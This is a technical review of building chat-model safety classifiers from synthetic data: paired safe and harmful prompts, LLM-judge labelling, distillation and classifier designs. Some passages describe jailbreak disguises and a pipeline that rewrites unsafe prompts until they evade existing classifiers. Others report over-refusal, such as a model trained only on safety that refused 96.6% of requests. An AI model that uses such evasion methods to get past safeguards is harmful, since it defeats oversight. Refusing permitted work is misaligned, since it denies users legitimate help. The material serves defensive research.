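HaloGuard's developers start from the policy instead of editing finished texts. Every harmful subcategory must have a safe counterpart, and the build stops if one is missing. The counterpart covers the same topic for one of nine legitimate purposes: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological (the origin of a word). For the arson subcategory, it might be about how investigators detect traces of fuel after a fire.

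The specification for each counterpart names four to six real laws, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents. A check using web searches found and corrected errors in about 3% of these references. The one-to-one rule applies to subcategories, not individual prompts. The source pool has 155,769 safe twins, but only 231,231 records are linked to a partner, fewer than two per twin.

Each specification ends by forbidding operational detail, meaning information that would help someone carry out the harm. Otherwise the generator might put harmful instructions into a safe example, and the classifier would learn that such instructions are safe. A later check rejects or rewrites any example that contains them. A safe example can also be too general to help the classifier learn the boundary between safe and harmful content.

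HaloGuard's safe halves differ from the harmful ones by more than a minimal edit, unlike the rewritten film reviews. They are closer to what real people ask, but they give the classifier more cues to exploit. It could learn that any mention of a law or a historical event makes a prompt safe, and an attacker could then add "for my history essay" to a harmful request. HaloGuard's developers reduce this risk by applying disguises, including educational pretexts and false claims of authority, to both halves of a pair.

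Making safe training examples resemble harmful ones also matters. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter chat model refused 17.5% of harmless requests that used role-play or other framings typical of jailbreaks.

The ban on operational detail could create a cue that disguises don't remove. If the safe example in each pair never asks for working instructions, a classifier may learn to flag every practical question about a sensitive topic, including legitimate ones.

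### Two kinds of false alarm

*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes boundary false alarms from baseline false alarms. In a boundary false alarm, the classifier flags a safe prompt, such as a question about the history of terrorism, because its topic or wording is close to that of a harmful one. In a baseline false alarm, it flags a prompt unrelated to any harmful topic, perhaps because the user writes aggressively, formats the text oddly or uses an alarming word innocently.

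Safe prompts near a policy boundary can have a higher error rate than other safe prompts and still cause fewer false alarms, if they are rare enough. Suppose a product receives 10,000 safe prompts, 200 of them near a boundary. If the classifier flags 20% of those 200 and 1% of the rest, it raises 40 false alarms on the prompts near the boundary and 98 on the others.

HaloGuard's developers use pairs and other boundary examples to reduce boundary false alarms, and examples from the 17 files on ordinary subjects to reduce baseline false alarms. Safety datasets contain so much harmful text that a classifier can learn to treat anything unfamiliar as suspicious, and the ordinary examples counter this. The pipeline steers many of them towards phrases that also occur in harmful prompts, and one category consists of innocent role-play and other framings that look like jailbreaks, so they are not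 a random sample of everyday prompts.

The developers planned an English-only version with 30% harmful, 40% boundary and 30% ordinary examples. In the English part of the finished multilingual dataset, the shares are about 45%, 47% and 8%. The published false positive rates don't separate false alarms on boundary examples from those on ordinary ones, so readers can't tell whether training on so few ordinary examples causes more false alarms on ordinary ones.

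### Contrast examples in other datasets

Other developers also generate safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, but mostly without matching each to a particular harmful prompt. For WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write two kinds. One follows ten types of harmless question from XSTest, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and questions about the privacy of fictional characters. The other discusses sensitive topics safely.

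The team then disguised both harmful and safe prompts with two to seven tactics taken from real users' jailbreaks. Among the synthetic prompts included without a response, the disguised ones are split between 11,289 harmful and 11,411 safe, so a disguise is almost no help in predicting the label. The undisguised ones are less balanced, with 10,451 harmful and 3,086 safe.

Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) reused the ten XSTest types for *Granite Guardian*, IBM's family of safety classifiers. They gave two open language models a description and examples of each type and asked for five new requests at a time. In the instruction, they illustrated the aim with the question "How do I smash a ball in tennis?", which contains a violent word but is harmless.

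They rewrote only harmful prompts with their 24 disguise strategies, which could teach a classifier that the disguise itself is harmful. This is partly intentional, because their policy treats an attempt to manipulate the model as a risk in its own right. Using XSTest's prompt types in training makes XSTest a less independent test of both WildGuard and Granite Guardian.

Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, a family of small encoder classifiers, instead made safe text part of their list of categories. The list has three levels and 854 categories at the lowest one, of which 24 are safe. These cover subjects such as replies to hate speech, defensive cybersecurity and general medical information. Opir's training data comes from several steps:

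1. A language model writes 30 unsafe prompts for each category.
2. The pipeline repeatedly modifies these prompts until they get past existing safety classifiers, and a panel of three language models checks that they are still unsafe.
3. The developers add safe contrast examples from the safe categories.
4. A small chat model writes responses to the prompts, and language models judge whether those responses are safe.
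5. Another model translates the prompts and responses, for a total of 23 languages.

The developers also add parts of the AEGIS2.0 and WildGuard training data. The English set for the full classifier has 426,356 examples, and the multilingual one has 1,106,635.

Contrast examples don't seem to prevent every kind of false alarm equally well. Stepanov and Smechov tested whether four encoder classifiers chose the right category. The largest Opir model was the most accurate on XSTest, at 94.4%. On the hard part of OR-Bench, another test made of safe prompts that look harmful, it scored 32.7%, while a competing model scored 53.5%. These figures are only indirect evidence, because choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean a false alarm. Stepanov and Smechov plan to add contrast examples in the style of OR-Bench.

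### Does pairing help?

Developers can test whether pairing harmful examples with similar safe ones helps by running an ablation, in which they retrain the classifier without the pairing and compare the results. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls pairing its main defence against the keyword shortcut but doesn't report this ablation. The classifier's good benchmark scores could also come from other parts of the data, such as the realistic style or the ordinary safe examples.

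In their ablations, Rao and colleagues removed all the undisguised synthetic prompts together, harmful and safe, so the results don't isolate the effect of the safe contrast prompts. The average F1 for prompt classification on public test sets fell from 86.1% to 83.6%, while F1 on their own test set rose from 88.9% to 89.8%. Sharma and colleagues' experiment with the harmless list comes closer to isolating the effect of safe contrast prompts because it removed only safe examples, but those examples weren't matched to individual harmful prompts.

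The closest test of pairing harmful prompts with safe ones concerns a chat model's refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues used a generator to write a harmful paraphrase and a safe counterpart for each harmful political prompt. They tested the trained models on 1,539 pairs made the same way from a separate collection of prompts.

| | Without pair data | With pair data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe halves refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
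| Harmful halves refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |

Training on pair data prevented 443 wrongful refusals but also 64 correct ones. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so pairing may not account for all of this large improvement. A classifier trained on pairs could also behave differently from a chat model.

### When the text doesn't settle the question

Some requests have no counterfactual pair because the harmful and safe versions would have identical wording. Padhi and colleagues give "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as an example of a harmful prompt, but the user may have stolen the phone or may be trying to unlock one that belonged to their late father. No training method can recover information that isn't in the text, so the policy needs a rule for unclear cases. AILuminate's rule treats truly ambiguous text as acceptable.

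Pairs of safe and harmful prompts are most useful when the two prompts ask for different information. If the safe prompt differs only by an added reason, such as "I've forgotten the pin code to my own phone," a thief could write it too. HaloGuard also disguises harmful prompts with false claims of authority, which should teach the classifier not to trust what users say about themselves. If the classifier has to ignore such claims in harmful prompts, the same kind of claim can't reliably make a prompt safe.

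Dual-use questions are difficult even when the user's purpose is clear, because the same answer can serve good and bad ends. An answer to the safe question about spotting fake reviews would also help someone who writes them. HaloGuard's policy counts authorised security testing as safe but forbids operational detail in safe examples, so it is unclear how the classifier should treat an authorised tester who asks for a working attack script.

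The right label may also depend on the product. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant built on the same model may need different boundaries for political topics. A pair written for one could be mislabeled for the other.

The classifier has to judge a request for fiction by what the story would contain. "Write a scene in which a burglar panics when the alarm goes off" is safe. "Write a scene in which a burglar explains, step by step, how to disable this alarm" is still a request for instructions, even though it is framed as fiction. HaloGuard's policy permits thrillers and battle scenes, but its developers had to write some examples by hand to correct false positives on fiction. This suggests that the classifier hadn't fully learned the distinction from the generated data.

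### Whose view of intent?

One objection to counterfactual pairs is that they teach the classifier their author's view of which purposes are legitimate. They also concentrate training on the cases where people are most likely to disagree. The WildGuard annotators agreed only moderately on which prompts were harmful, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that others may prefer different harm categories. Stepanov and Smechov warn that labels for educational discussion of dangerous topics and quotations of harmful text can be subjective.

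HaloGuard's developers also used their own policy to review 1,420 cases in which the classifier disagreed with a benchmark label, and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 731. One was "Write a plan for world domination", which the benchmark labels harmful and the developers consider an obvious exaggeration. Many people would agree with the developers about that prompt, but a review that uses the policy as its standard can't show that the policy is right.

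Every labelled dataset reflects someone's view of intent, but a written policy at least lets others inspect that view. A reader can check which innocent uses the policy's arson entry lists and object if one is missing. A company that disagrees can change the entry and generate new pairs of examples. However, the policy shows only what the developers asked for. To find out what the classifier learned from, someone also has to read the pairs that the generator wrote.

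## Synthetic responses and machine-made labels

A response classifier needs examples of chat models' replies, which are harder to make than prompts. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a pipeline that sends such requests to an ordinary model mostly collects refusals. Padhi and colleagues saw this when they searched 11,000 exchanges for cases that were difficult for an early version of their classifier. The classifier flagged the model's answer as unsafe in only 409 exchanges.

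Labelling is harder too, because each answer needs its own label and some are hard to judge. If someone asks how to forge a payslip, an answer of only "use a good printer" could be labelled safe or unsafe. A developer who copied the prompt's label onto every answer would train the classifier to ignore the answers, since the prompt alone would predict the label.

### Different answers to the same prompt

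Developers therefore collect several answers to the same prompt. For WildGuard, Rao and colleagues gathered a refusal and a compliant answer to each of 17,821 synthetic prompts (10,551 harmful and 7,270 harmless). The resulting 35,642 prompt-answer pairs include refusals and compliant answers to harmful prompts, as well as overcautious refusals of harmless ones.

A model can comply with a harmful request and still write nothing dangerous, so the team had GPT-4 label the answers from open models and moved those that didn't match their intended category. An early version of the classifier also mislabeled some kinds of answer, mostly ones that comply but add warnings. To correct this, GPT-4 wrote 1,167 refusals and 1,167 compliant answers with similar features.

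Padhi and colleagues used three open models to answer the synthetic prompts for Granite Guardian. They sent each harmless prompt in three versions: with an instruction to comply, with an instruction to refuse, and with no added instruction. They sent harmful prompts unchanged. Human annotators then labelled about 2,000 of the synthetic pairs, judging the prompt and the response separately.

In *HarmAug* (2024), Lee, Seong and colleagues paired each synthetic harmful prompt with a refusal, a harmful answer and an empty answer. The empty answer lets the same classifier also learn to judge prompts that have no answer.

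Prompt examples can partly make up for scarce response examples. A version of WildGuard trained only to detect harmful responses averaged an F1 of 76.4% on public response tests, while a version also trained to classify prompts and refusals averaged 82.4%. But on WildGuard's own test set, the gain was only 0.6 points.

### Labels from the request, a judge or a person

As with prompts, the easiest way to label a synthetic response is to use the label in the request that generated it. However, *CHILLGuard* (2026), which describes a Chinese safety classifier, warns that generated texts can miss their intended category. For example, a model asked to comply may refuse or give an answer too vague to help anyone.

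In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) treat all such labels as weak. They train a classifier and measure its loss on each example, which grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Examples whose loss stays high after several passes may have wrong labels, so they remove them. Applied to existing public training data, this filtering raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat and from 0.83 to 0.87 on WildGuard's test set. But a correctly labelled example near the boundary between safe and unsafe can also have a high loss, so the filter can remove it too.

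The same team then rewarded a generator for writing examples whose labels were hard for the classifier to predict. The generator soon began producing unsafe responses to safe prompts and safe responses to unsafe prompts, because a wrong label is very hard to predict. A second round of this training lowered the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat from 0.57 to 0.47.

A separate judge can catch such mismatches. To check GPT-4's labels, Rao and colleagues had people label a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 95% of refusal labels, 92% of prompt-harm labels and 82% of response-harm labels. The last figure is accurate to within about three percentage points. Not every disagreement is GPT-4's mistake, because the people who labelled WildGuard's test set agreed only moderately with one another about which responses were harmful. Reviewing a sample measures the error rate but doesn't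 correct the wrong labels in the rest of the dataset.

A judge's bias affects all of its labels, which is a serious problem for anyone who labels a whole training set with one model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing the safety of fine-tuned chat models, scores responses by a majority vote of three judges. Rescoring the same responses with each judge alone turned some apparent safety improvements into losses.

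### A vote of seven judges

Having several models vote on each label reduces the effect of any one model's bias. *CHILLGuard* uses four models, with a fifth to break ties. The largest published example is in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which is mainly a comparison of encoders with larger judges. Jeon, Medler and colleagues sent 9,968 prompts to 16 chat models, using several attack techniques, and collected 563,216 prompt-response pairs. Seven judges labelled each response safe or harmful, and the majority decided. Two were Llama Guard models, and five were general-purpose models with instructions for judging safety.

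Fleiss' kappa (κ), which Rao and colleagues used to compare their human annotators, has this formula:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of judge pairs that agree, averaged over all texts. If five of seven judges vote "harmful" and two vote "safe", 11 of the 21 possible pairs agree, or 52%. Pₑ is the share that would agree if the judges voted at random with the same overall proportion of "harmful" votes. If 20% of all votes are "harmful", Pₑ is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and judges who agree 75% of the time have a kappa of only (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22.

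The seven judges in Jeon and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.23, and their disagreement was systematic. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two judges, was 0.67 between the judges based on the SorryBench and AILuminate benchmarks. It was only 0.03 between StrongReject and Claude Judge, although both run on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. StrongReject scores responses against a rubric and gives more weight to whether the model complied. A judge's instructions can evidently affect its labels more than the underlying model does, and a majority label from such a panel combines several labeling policies.

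Jeon and colleagues then kept only the responses that either no judge or at least five judges called harmful. This removed 45.4% of the rows, leaving about 307,000, and raised kappa to about 0.81. Most of that rise comes from the rule itself, which deletes the rows where the judges disagree, so it doesn't show that the remaining labels are right.

The team trained encoders of two sizes on the full and the filtered data. The results below are for test responses on which the judges largely agreed. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on which one the developer chooses.

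| Encoder | Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | full | 0.956 | 0.688 | 0.800 | 0.930 |
| 150 million parameters | filtered | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.853 | 0.883 |
| 400 million parameters | full | 0.984 | 0.750 | 0.851 | 0.960 |
| 400 million parameters | filtered | 0.904 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.922 |

Filtering raised F1 by about five points because the encoders caught more harmful responses. But AUPRC fell for both encoders, so they became worse at ranking harmful responses above safe ones. Some or all of the F1 gain may come from flagging more responses, which lowering the threshold would also have done.

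Jeon and colleagues also found that F1 was much higher on this agreed subset than on the full test set, and take this as a sign that label noise is a main limit on performance. But removing disputed cases also makes a test easier, so the comparison can't show which explains the higher F1. The test labels are in some doubt too. The paper says they describe the prompts, not the responses, but its precision and recall figures imply that only about 5% of the full test set is labeled harmful, which is surprisingly low for two benchmarks built around harmful requests.

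Discarding disputed cases also harms training. Jeon and colleagues' rule removes a safe response if it gets one "harmful" vote, but keeps a harmful response that gets two "safe" votes. Safe responses near the boundary between safe and harmful are the most likely to get a stray "harmful" vote. The filter also removes more of some attacks than others. Agreement was lowest, at 0.095, for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, so the filtered training data may contain few of them.

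Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, kept the conversations on which their labelling models disagreed and had human experts settle them. Three models from different companies labelled 32,460 conversations and agreed on both the verdict and the harm categories in 20,133. The experts decided the other 12,327, or 38% of the dataset.

*DT-Guard* (2026) describes a cheaper compromise for a training set with 361,460 response examples and 450,437 prompt examples. Experts review a label only when repeated votes by language models unanimously favour changing it. They then confirm the correction or remove the example. The dataset also has a "borderline" label for cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

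### Debate

Judges can also argue about a label before they vote. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, use such debates to check synthetic examples for a company's own rules, such as a ban on giving health advice. The process has four steps:

1. The generator writes an example close to the policy boundary, with a requested label and a reason for it.
2. An advocate argues for that label and never changes its position.
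3. Two judges give their verdicts independently and can revise them in a second round, after reading the arguments.
4. If both judges accept the label, the example goes into the training set. Otherwise the generator rewrites it using their objections, and the debate starts again. The pipeline discards an example that keeps failing.

In one debate, the text explained how vaccine adjuvants (ingredients that strengthen the immune response) work, and the requested label was "no health advice". One judge first called the text advice because it was a borderline case, but changed its verdict after reading the other arguments that the text recommends nothing.

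Classifiers trained on debated examples correctly labelled 85% of a human-labelled test set. Accuracy was 58% when the generated examples weren't checked, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. A model working alone apparently tends to confirm its first judgment. Accuracy without checks was low partly because the generated cases were deliberately difficult, and a pipeline that generates blatant cases should produce fewer wrong labels.

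It isn't clear that the debate itself helps. Mazza and Levi don't compare it with a plain vote of two judges, so the improvement could come from having a second opinion and rewriting the rejected examples. The advocate may do harm, because it always defends the requested label and could persuade a judge to drop a correct objection. The generator, advocate and judges also all use the same model, GPT-5-mini.

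### Distilling a large classifier into a small one

A developer who already has a good classifier can use it as the judge. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, with eight billion parameters, as the teacher and an encoder with 435 million as the student. They trained the student on WildGuard's training data plus answers to 100,000 synthetic harmful prompts, which the teacher labelled.

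For each example, let p be the teacher's probability that the text is harmful, q the student's, and c the label in the dataset (1 for harmful, 0 for safe). Training adjusts the student to lower the average of this loss:

loss = (1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q) + λ · BCE(c, q)

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

BCE(c, q) = −c log q − (1 − c) log(1 − q)

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the student gives the same probability as the teacher. The second, binary cross-entropy, is small when the student gives a high probability to the dataset's label. (The paper omits this term's minus signs, and minimizing it as printed would reward wrong answers.) The weight λ balances the two terms, and Lee and colleagues set it to 0.5.

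The teacher's output can serve as a soft or a hard label. A soft label is the probability itself, such as 0.55, which a hard label would round to 1. If the teacher scores a text at 0.55 and the student scores it at 0.60, the first term of the loss is about 0.005 with the soft label, so it barely changes the student's score. With the hard label the term is 0.51, which pushes the student's score towards 1 even though the teacher's score was close to 0.5.

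Soft labels therefore carry more information, but hard labels worked best when Lee and colleagues compared them. With hard labels, the two loss terms are identical on a synthetic example, because the teacher supplied both c and p, so the student learns to copy the teacher's verdict. If the dataset and the teacher disagree on a WildGuard example, the loss is lowest when the student outputs 0.5. Hard labels can therefore still convey some uncertainty, which may be one reason why soft labels brought no improvement.

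The teacher averaged an F1 of 0.708 and an AUPRC of 0.772 over four public test sets. The student averaged 0.727 and 0.796 without the synthetic data, and 0.736 and 0.836 with it. The student can beat the teacher because it is also trained on WildGuard's labels, and one of the four test sets comes from the same source as those labels.

Almost all of the improvement from synthetic data was on the two prompt-only tests, where AUPRC rose by 0.07 and 0.09. On the two response tests, AUPRC changed by less than 0.01. The synthetic responses therefore had little effect on response classification, though they may have helped the student model distinguish the two tasks.

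Every synthetic prompt in this method is meant to be harmful, so the student gets no new safe examples for contrast. *HarmAug-Guard*, Mozilla.ai's documentation page for the released student, lists a false positive rate of 3.6% on the safe prompts in XSTest but 28.8% on those in OR-Bench.

### How good a checker needs to be

Every check accepts some wrong labels and rejects some right ones. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically how these errors affect a simple classifier. In the paper's model, each text is a point in high-dimensional space. One class scatters around a centre μ and the other around −μ, with the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise in every direction. The generator estimates the centres and the spread from a limited number of real examples, so its texts differ slightly from real ones.

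Three numbers describe the labels and the checker:

- ε is the share of synthetic examples with a wrong label.
- φ is the chance that the checker keeps a correctly labelled example.
- ρ is the chance that it keeps a wrongly labelled one.

If 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong, a checker that keeps 90% of the correctly labeled examples and 20% of the mislabeled ones reduces the error rate to 5.3%. Out of 10,000 examples, it keeps 7,600, made up of 7,200 of the 8,000 correct ones and 400 of the 2,000 wrong ones. It also discards 800 correct examples, which is a more serious loss if most of them are boundary cases.

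El Firdoussi and colleagues then train a linear classifier, which scores a point by a weighted sum of its coordinates, on real examples and the synthetic ones the checker kept. In their main theorem, they prove that its scores for new real texts follow a bell curve centered at m for one class and −m for the other, both with standard deviation s. Its accuracy is Φ(m/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Wrong labels move the two curves closer together, and having few examples relative to the number of dimensions widens them.

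The result is simplest when all training data is synthetic and the texts themselves are perfectly realistic. Then m is proportional to

φ(1 − ε) − ρε

which is the share of examples that the checker keeps with right labels minus the share it keeps with wrong ones. The classifier is reduced to guessing when the two are equal, at

ε* = φ / (φ + ρ)

For the checker in the example, ε* is 0.9 / 1.1, or about 82%. For a checker that keeps right and wrong labels equally often, it is 50%.

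An earlier analysis assumed unlimited data and found a sudden jump at this point, with perfect results just below it. El Firdoussi and colleagues show that accuracy changes gradually when data is limited, so cutting the errors from 20% to 5% is worthwhile even though both are far below 82%. Their general theorem also implies that checking labels can't make up for unrealistic texts, because accuracy suffers if the generator gets the spread of real data wrong, even when every label is right.

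Two experiments test these ideas on language models. In the first, the team trained an 11-billion-parameter chat model to prefer safe responses, using 5,000 human examples and up to 35,000 synthetic ones. They swapped the safe and unsafe responses in 10% or 50% of the synthetic examples, then simulated two checkers to filter them. The better checker kept 90% of the correctly labeled examples and 20% of the swapped ones, while the other kept half of each. As the team added synthetic data, safety rose steadily with the better checker, but with the other it fell at first and improved only with very large amounts. In the second experiment, models learned to classify answers as safe or unsafe, and data from an 8-billion-parameter generator helped more than data from a 2-billion-parameter one.

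These results broadly fit the theory, but its numbers are not a guide for a real pipeline. Safe and harmful texts don't form two symmetrical clouds, and most safety classifiers aren't linear. The theory also assumes that whether a label is wrong, and whether the checker detects the error, don't depend on what the text says. The simulated checker in the first experiment meets this assumption because its errors are random by design, but a language model's errors do depend on the text.

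### Errors that the generator and judge share

Suppose the policy allows questions about picking the lock on one's own front door, but the generator and the judge both classify any question about picking locks as harmful. The generator then labels the allowed questions harmful, and the judge approves those labels. In the theory's terms, ρ is close to 1 for this kind of error, however low it is on average.

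If 500 of the 2,000 wrong labels in the earlier example are of this kind, the checker keeps all 500, plus 20% of the other 1,500, which is 300. It still keeps 7,200 correct examples, so 10% of the remaining labels are wrong instead of 5.3%. These errors also do more damage than random ones. Random errors on similar texts partly cancel out, but the classifier learns a wrong rule from 500 consistent errors. Generating more data with the same models only adds more examples of that rule.

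A larger panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. Even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

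All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous labels were correct 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel. Kohli's items are often ambiguous and have nothing to do with safety, so the rates may differ for safety labels. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that unanimous labels are correct, including the "safe" labels that Jeon and colleagues kept.

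Many of a judge's errors are random, and training can average those out. In one of Mazza and Levi's tests, GPT-5-mini was right on 73% of human-labelled examples when asked directly whether a text contained health advice. A smaller model trained on examples that GPT-5-mini had written and debated was right on 89%.

To find a shared error, a developer needs labels from outside the group of models, usually from people who know the policy. The review has to cover each subject separately, because an error about locks hardly changes the overall average. WildGuard has 13 harm categories, so a sample of 500 contains fewer than 40 examples of each on average. For a category with 82% agreement, 40 examples give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, enough to hide a systematic mistake.

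## Transformer designs for safety classification

The same labelled examples can train several kinds of transformer. The choice affects how quickly the classifier works, how much text it can handle at once, and whether it outputs a bare score or an explanation. This section compares how each design would handle an invented prompt, "can i use my neighbours wifi without them knowing".

### An encoder with a classification head

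An encoder turns the prompt into a verdict in four steps:

1. Software splits the prompt into tokens and adds a special token at the start.
2. The layers update every token's list of numbers, drawing on the whole prompt.
3. The classification head takes one list, h, to represent the whole prompt. This is usually the list for the special token or an average over all tokens. The head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results and a constant: z = w · h + b.
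4. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns z into a score between 0 and 1. If z is 1.2, the score is 0.77, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the prompt.

Training minimises the binary cross-entropy from the distillation loss, which is −log q for a harmful example and −log(1 − q) for a safe one, where q is the score. At a score of 0.77, the loss is 0.26 if the label is "harmful" and 1.46 if it is "safe". The slope of the loss with respect to z is the score minus the label (1 for harmful, 0 for safe), so here it is −0.23 for a harmful example and +0.77 for a safe one. Training therefore changes the weights more after a wrong verdict than after a right one, and most after a confident mistake.

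To classify several harm categories, the head computes one z per category, and training sums their losses. The policy is stored only in the weights, so a developer who adds a category has to add an output and retrain.

Older encoders also have short context windows. Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's 86-million-parameter encoder for detecting jailbreaks, can read only 512 tokens at once. For its tests, *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a classifier from the software company ServiceNow, split longer texts into overlapping chunks and used the highest chunk score.

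Each additional chunk increases the chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of safe chunks, and its errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%, of safe texts with 40 chunks. Llama Prompt Guard 2 had a false positive rate of 17% on ordinary attack tests and 71% on records of AI agents at work, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Those records also differ in content, so chunking may explain only part of the increase. A classifier can also miss harm that is spread over several chunks. Newer encoders, such as the ModernBERT family, have longer context windows.

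### A decoder that writes its verdict

A generative classifier receives the prompt within a longer set of instructions. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The generative version receives a task description, label definitions, a list of harm categories, the conversation and the required output format. It writes the verdict on one line and the categories on another. When judging a chat model's answer, it adds a line stating whether the answer is a refusal.

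Training uses the same next-token cross-entropy as ordinary language modelling, but usually only on the tokens of the verdict:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct output. If the correct label is the single token "unsafe" and the model gives it a probability of 0.72, the loss is −log 0.72, or 0.33.

A written label is only a yes or no, but a developer can get a score from the probabilities behind it. Suppose that, for the wifi prompt, the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over tokens that aren't valid labels. The score is the share of "unsafe" among the valid labels:

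score = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe)) = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80

If the tokenizer splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", the developer multiplies the probability of "un" by the probability of "safe" after "un". If these probabilities are 0.75 and 0.96, the product is again 0.72.

This score is closely related to an encoder's. A decoder gives every token v in its vocabulary a number z_v and computes p(v) by dividing e^(z_v) by the sum of these terms over the whole vocabulary. The sum cancels in the score, leaving

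score = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

In most decoders, each logit z_v is a weighted sum of the entries in the last token's final hidden vector, so the difference between two labels' logits is also a weighted sum of those entries. A generative classifier with two one-token labels is therefore equivalent to a classification head whose weights are the difference between the label tokens' output weights. Unlike a classification head, it can also generate a category or a reason after the label.

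### Qwen3Guard and its "controversial" label

Zhao and colleagues trained the generative version on more than 1.19 million examples, 41% of them prompts and 59% responses, written by people and by language models. To get unsafe responses, they used base models, which developers haven't trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, which had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled sample. They also generated pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". These pairs keep the classifier from associating "make" with harm, but they differ in topic, so they teach it less about intent than the counterfactual pairs in HaloGuard's data.

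Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Few existing examples had this label, so the team created more:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, they trained a strict model and a permissive one by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Both models labelled the other half, and texts on which they disagreed became "controversial".
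4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process.

Zhao and colleagues describe step 2 inconsistently. They first report that adding safe examples makes a model more permissive, but then write that the strict model had the extra safe examples. The second statement is probably the mistake.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then served as the teacher for correcting the labels, which raised the 4-billion-parameter classifier's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

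An application can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. If the probabilities for the wifi prompt are 0.30 for "safe", 0.45 for "controversial" and 0.25 for "unsafe", strict mode flags it and loose mode doesn't. On prompts from the original Aegis dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode scores higher, with 82.8% compared to 68.9% in strict mode.

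The published average of 90.0% over seven English prompt tests uses the better mode for each test. In the same results, strict mode alone averages 86.2% and loose mode 86.3%, both slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, a competing 7-billion-parameter classifier. A company can choose the mode that suits its policy by testing both on labelled examples, but it can't switch modes for each prompt according to the right answer.

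Training with the middle label improves results. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it raised F1 on ToxicChat from 71.1% to 80.9% in loose mode and on Aegis from 86.1% to 90.9% in strict mode. But Zhao and colleagues compare it only with a binary classifier's written label, and moving the threshold on that classifier's score might bring much of the same benefit. The middle label also records disagreement between two models, so it can miss texts that people dispute but both models judge the same way.

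The team also used the classifier as a reward for training a chat model, Qwen3-4B. Rewarding only safety raised the share of safe answers on a test made up mostly of jailbreaks from 47.5% to 99.7%, but it also raised the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the reward also included helpfulness and a penalty for refusals, the model gave safe answers 86.5% of the time and refused 5.3% of the time.

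### A decoder with a head

A decoder can also have a classification head. The head normally uses the last token, the only one that can attend to the whole input.

To judge the wifi prompt, Qwen3Guard's streaming version takes the numbers for the marker that closes the user's message and passes them through a small layer. One output gives probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and another for the harm categories. Both use softmax, which makes each set of probabilities add up to 1. The loss for each output is categorical cross-entropy, −log of the probability given to the correct class. Training ignores the category loss for safe prompts because they have no harm category.

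The two versions of Qwen3Guard start from the same family of chat models, so comparing their scores shows roughly how much the head lowers performance. With the better mode chosen for each test, the average F1 on English prompts is 1.8 points lower with the head for the smallest model, 0.2 for the middle one and 1.7 for the largest. The comparison isn't exact, because the streaming version, which has the head, also learned to judge unfinished answers. The loss is small, and the head means the classifier doesn't have to generate any text.

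### An encoder that reads the label names

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, put the names of the possible labels into an encoder's input. Their classifier has 0.3 billion parameters and handles the wifi prompt as follows:

1. Software writes out each task and its labels, such as "prompt safety" with "safe" and "unsafe", and puts a special marker before each label. The prompt comes after this list.
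2. The encoder processes everything together, so each label's marker can draw on the prompt, and the prompt's tokens can draw on the labels.
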